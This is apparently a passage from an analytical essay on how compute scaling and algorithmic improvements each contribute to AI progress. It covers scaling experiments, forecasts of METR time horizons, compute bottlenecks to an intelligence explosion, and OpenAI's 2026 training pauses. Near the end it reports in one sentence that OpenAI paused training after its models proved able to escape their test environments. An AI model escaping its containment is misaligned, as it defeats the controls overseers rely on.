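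The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001. The larger risk is that the LSTMs could have been trained better. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They used a single layer because two layers did worse at the sizes they tested, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They acknowledge that better settings at every size might reduce the gap or even change the exponents.

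Other evidence on exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little change in scaling exponents across architectures or optimizers, but Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers scale better than LSTMs when modelling speech. The results of the new experiments match those of the first two studies on nearly everything except the switch to transformers, so the case that the exponent changed in language modelling depends heavily on that one comparison.

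Sanderson and colleagues (2025) estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed 20- to 50-fold at about 10^19 FLOP. The lines fitted by Gundlach and colleagues would give a reduction of roughly 120-fold there, which suggests that their extrapolation may be too steep. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which summarizes the Sanderson work, nevertheless reports that the largest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

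A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including newer kinds of mixture of experts and a newer optimizer. An author replied that the paper covers only innovations up to the first half of 2023 because it was meant to explain the 2024 estimate. This is a fair defence of the reconstruction, but it means the 88% share may not apply to recent progress.

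Some of the omitted techniques may be scale-dependent too. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies of mixture of experts in which the compute saving grows with scale. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20, while the reconstruction uses a constant 2-fold saving. It also cites a study of data filtering in which removing low-quality text helped at small scale, but keeping everything was best with enough compute. The interaction term d can therefore be positive for one improvement and negative for another, and a regression would estimate only a mixture of them.

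### Progress relative to what?

When improvements depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the same models are always 2 times as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

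Choosing a reference algorithm means choosing k. In the example of the single switch, the identity b/k = (total trend)/k − g gives a rate of 1.00 with the old architecture's k of 0.20 and zero with the new architecture's k of 0.342. Earlier sections treated differences between estimates of k as errors to reduce, but here both values are correct. The first rate shows how much compute developers save by not using the old architecture, and the second shows whether they are still improving the new one.

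A published doubling time is therefore incomplete without a reference algorithm and a level of compute. This matters most when someone extrapolates the figure. A forecaster could correctly predict that models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs will keep growing, yet wrongly expect future models to need less compute than today's transformers.

### Compute or time

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments show that a fixed set of algorithms can produce a growing efficiency advantage, and their extrapolation suggests that this could explain most of the measured gain up to 2023. They hedge this claim in a section heading, "Compute (Not Time) May Explain Most Algorithmic Progress", and *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also says only that the result "may imply" that compute scaling drives apparent algorithmic progress.

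But the results don't show that new ideas were unimportant. Someone had to invent the transformer before developers could benefit from scaling it, and it was already far more efficient than the LSTM at the compute levels of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues also convert compute into dates, so their reconstruction can't be used to test whether performance followed compute more closely than it followed the date.

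Forethought uses the earlier version's figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if compute had stayed constant. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the actual compute trend, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to transformers, and without the switch the doubling time would be much longer. Holding compute constant at a level above 10^18 FLOP would have given a larger gain.

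More recent progress is harder to attribute to compute. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose in the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of web text and ran no experiments on data quality or post-training. A type of post-training that rewards models for correct answers produced most of the gains in reasoning since 2024. Forethought thinks this method probably works better in large models, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. But it says nobody has measured how the method's efficiency gain changes with compute.

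### When better algorithms need more compute

Economists usually treat algorithms and compute as multipliers of each other. In an appendix to their 2026 paper on AI systems that improve themselves, Cunningham and colleagues write this as C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the efficiency of algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling either A or T doubles C. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, with models of up to 29 million parameters, show that the gain from better algorithms varied over the range they covered. Cunningham and colleagues say these results "show conclusively" that the equation is wrong, because past improvements have favoured large scales, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from models this small.

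As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues propose

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. If compute then rises to 1,000, capability jumps to a million. A tenfold increase in compute has produced a hundredfold increase in capability, half of it in log terms from algorithms that already existed. An analyst who used C = A × T would credit that half to new algorithms discovered while compute was growing.

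In this model, fixed compute limits how far research on algorithms can raise capability, however good the researchers are. But Cunningham and colleagues don't use this model in their main calculation.

They also offer an explanation that, if correct, would make the historical pattern a poor guide. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had reason to look for them. If compute were fixed, the same researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Experiments that compare existing algorithms at different scales can't test this explanation, because they include only methods developed while compute was growing.

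## Forecasting when compute growth changes

If training compute keeps growing at its past rate and its relationship with performance stays the same, a forecaster doesn't need to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms. Frontier capability has risen by 0.55 units a year, so it should rise by another 1.1 in two years, whether the compute slope k is 0.12 or 0.22. The forecaster does need to separate them if compute growth speeds up or slows down. So do developers whose compute stays fixed and regulators who set compute thresholds, because both need to know what better algorithms add at a fixed amount of compute.

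### When compute growth halves

Suppose g falls from 1.50 to 0.75, so that compute grows 2.1-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, only the part of the trend that comes from compute, gk, halves. With k at 0.12, that part falls from 0.18 to 0.09, and the total falls to 0.46. With k at 0.22, it falls from 0.33 to 0.165, and the total falls to 0.385.

But algorithms may not keep improving at the same pace, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth of research compute, both parts of the trend halve and the total falls to 0.275 for any value of k.

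| Compute growth | Algorithms unaffected, k = 0.12 | Algorithms unaffected, k = 0.22 | Algorithms proportional to compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues (g = 1.50) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Halves (g = 0.75) | 0.46 | 0.385 | 0.275 |
| Stops (g = 0) | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0 in the long run |
| Doubles (g = 3.00) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.10 |

If compute growth halves, the forecast rate of improvement differs by 0.075 units a year depending on the disputed value of k, and by 0.11 to 0.185 units a year depending on whether algorithmic progress slows too. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take 2.3 or 2.7 years, depending on k, if algorithmic progress continued at the same rate, and 3.8 years if it slowed in proportion to compute growth.

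The value of k matters more for a single unusually large training run, because ten times the compute adds 0.28 units at the lower k and 0.51 at the higher k. Any effect on algorithms would come later, and only if compute for experiments also grew.

### How research compute could drive algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues use the proportional assumption to forecast METR's time horizons. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is the efficiency of algorithms and C is training compute. With k now measuring the effect of log compute on the log time horizon:

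growth of time horizon = k × (growth of C + growth of A)

A second equation describes research, with E as the compute used for experiments:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows at a constant exponential rate, this ratio settles at a constant value, and A's growth rate is then λ/β times that of E.

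Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research and development compute, so both grow at the rate g. The time horizon then grows at k × (1 + λ/β) × g. They conclude that k is constant because time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Halving g therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons. A forecaster who accepts this doesn't need to estimate k and λ/β separately, because dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth gives k × (1 + λ/β).

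The steady trends can't show that compute caused the algorithmic progress, because both lines would have been just as straight if algorithms had improved at a steady pace for unrelated reasons. The proportionality comes from the research equation, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. They also say that their results from model families can't distinguish their model from others in which k is constant.

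The forecast also leaves out the time algorithmic progress takes to adjust. With λ at 1, if compute growth halved, the growth rate of A would take about six and a half months to get halfway to its new level. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would be improving at 40% of the original rate after one year and 25% after two.

This gradual decline depends on improvements becoming harder to find. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, also makes progress depend on research compute, but assumes that research becomes more productive as AI improves. Its model begins once AI can automate machine learning engineering, and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. In this model, progress would continue and even speed up if compute stopped growing. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether research needs compute and whether it gets harder.

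### The forecast delays

Whitfill and colleagues estimate future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assume that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

A model that accounts for slowing compute growth forecasts a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than the 2029 date given by simple trend extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models reach a given horizon later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows. Delays are also longer for longer tasks, for the same reason.

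Much of the delay comes from the assumption that algorithmic progress slows too. Suppose that when compute growth slows in 2028, models are still one year of progress, at the past trend, from a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability. By the study's figures, algorithms contributed about 46% of past growth in time horizons. If algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the remaining progress would take at most 2.2 years, even if compute stopped growing, and models would reach the milestone around 2030.

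The delay could also be longer than the main forecast suggests. When Whitfill and colleagues let the effect of compute weaken at larger scales, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability, relative to the trend, rose from two years to seven. Algorithmic improvements that help more at larger scales would also make a slowdown worse, since developers would have less compute to exploit them.

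### Was past growth constant?

The forecast assumes a constant ratio between horizon growth and compute growth, but growth in time horizons has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If compute growth was steady, the ratio was more than 50% higher in 2025 than over the whole period. Using the recent ratio would bring every milestone forward, but a few months of fast progress may not last.

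Data from 2026 haven't settled which ratio to use. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. At 80% success, the task horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If Naam is right, a one-month horizon on METR's tasks would not mean AI could do a month of ordinary research work.

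### Human researchers

The main model leaves out research staff. Whitfill and colleagues argue that compute may be the main bottleneck, and say that leaving staff out simplifies the forecast. In an appendix, they add human labour, with research weighted 0.67 on labour and 0.33 on experiments. In this version, if OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year throughout the slowdown, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

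Staff have probably grown faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of two- to threefold growth a year at leading companies. With g at 1.50, the appendix's formula gives a fall of 43% if staff grow 1.6-fold a year and 37% if they grow threefold. The trend of 0.55 units a year would then drop to 0.31 or 0.35. But the investment that pays for chips also pays for researchers, so hiring would probably slow too, bringing the fall back towards 50%.

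### AI researchers

AI systems that do research challenge the forecast more seriously, because better algorithms let a company run more of these systems on the same chips. The systems might also need fewer experiments than people do, by choosing them more carefully or learning more from small ones. Algorithms could then keep improving without more compute. Sceptics reply that someone still has to test ideas in large experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no software intelligence explosion, and say their model applies only until one begins.

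*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* works out when AI labour could cause explosive progress with a fixed amount of compute. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research.

- Below 1, a shortage of compute limits what extra labour can achieve. An explosion would require improvements to become easier to find, which the paper considers fairly implausible.
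- Above 1, labour can replace compute, and an explosion requires λ/β to be greater than 1. The appendix by Whitfill and colleagues uses an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, which is too close to the threshold to settle the question.
- At exactly 1, as that appendix assumes, its values rule out an explosion. If AI did all the researchers' work, algorithmic efficiency would grow 2.6 times as fast as compute in log terms, but halving compute growth would still halve progress.

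The paper estimates the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of four companies. It gets 2.58 if research depends on the total compute for experiments, and about zero if it depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of the largest models. The second estimate is particularly weak because the paper, lacking data, sets research compute at a third of training compute for every company and year, so the number of these large experiments never changes. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

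Tadepalli models only when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves a full account of compute's role in research to future work, so this analysis doesn't settle whether compute is a bottleneck either.

METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, which ended in October 2026, provides some evidence that progress can speed up without faster compute growth. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considers that figure very uncertain.

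If the total trend doubled from 0.55 while g stayed at 1.50, the time slope b would have to rise 2.5-fold with k at 0.12, or 3.5-fold with k at 0.22. That would contradict a model in which progress is proportional to the growth of training compute. It would conflict less with a model based on research compute, because AI systems that do research also use compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used by internal coding systems grew 100-fold in six months.

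METR's result warrants caution. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and METR says that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts the acceleration but notes that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Compute also kept growing, so the result doesn't show what AI researchers could achieve without more compute.

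Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without growth in compute or staff if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%, based on a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff that is probably too high.

The 15% threshold depends on how progress is split between algorithms and compute, because the threshold equals the growth rate of research effort divided by b. The calculation uses a threefold yearly efficiency gain and a slope of 6.5 index points. With a tenfold gain and the same total trend, the slope would be about 4.4 and the threshold about 11%, much closer to the estimate of 9%.

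METR's experiments with AI agents suggest that such an acceleration could stall. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run.

### Compute plans since the forecast

OpenAI's compute plans have grown since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. The company gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in a July presentation, as Stan reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The new total covers the period to the end of 2030 and includes compute for serving customers, which the forecast leaves out.

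Even the larger budget implies a slowdown in compute growth. If compute per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to triple every year for compute to keep growing 4.5-fold. On that path, a total of $856 billion from 2026 to 2030 would include only $7 billion in 2026, and actual spending that year is almost certainly far higher. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, OpenAI expects revenue of $36 billion this year and negative cash flow through 2030, with compute as its largest expense.

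If OpenAI spent $40 billion on compute in 2026, for example, the new total would allow compute to grow about 2.6-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold under the February target. Growth could still be faster at first and slower later, as in the 2025 forecast. The larger budget makes the slowdown milder, but g would be about 1, still a third below the past rate.

Other forecasters expect a slowdown for similar reasons. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete and that investors will want returns before they commit more money. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

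### Could the 2026 pauses help?

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued. The second pause affected the company's most capable models and lasted 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

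These pauses were too short to help separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Even if they had stopped all progress at OpenAI for 25 days, the loss would have been only 0.04 units at the trend of 0.55 a year, which is smaller than the typical error of 0.2 for a single model's score in the invented dataset. The hold on the largest run lasted longer, but OpenAI could use the chips for other work.

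OpenAI also restricted internet access during training and put more compute into studying how its models reason at the same time as the pauses. It says that meeting its new security standards delayed frontier research. Any change in performance would combine the effects of these changes with the effect of the lost compute, so the pauses fail the exclusion condition for an instrument. Their timing also depended on algorithmic quality, because OpenAI paused after its models proved capable of escaping their test environments.

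A slowdown in compute growth would have to last for years before we could reliably distinguish between progress of 0.385 and 0.275 units a year. If compute growth halved, and we had as many models per year and as much noise as in the invented dataset, the new trend's standard error would be 0.06 after two years, which is too large, and 0.033 after three, which is small enough.
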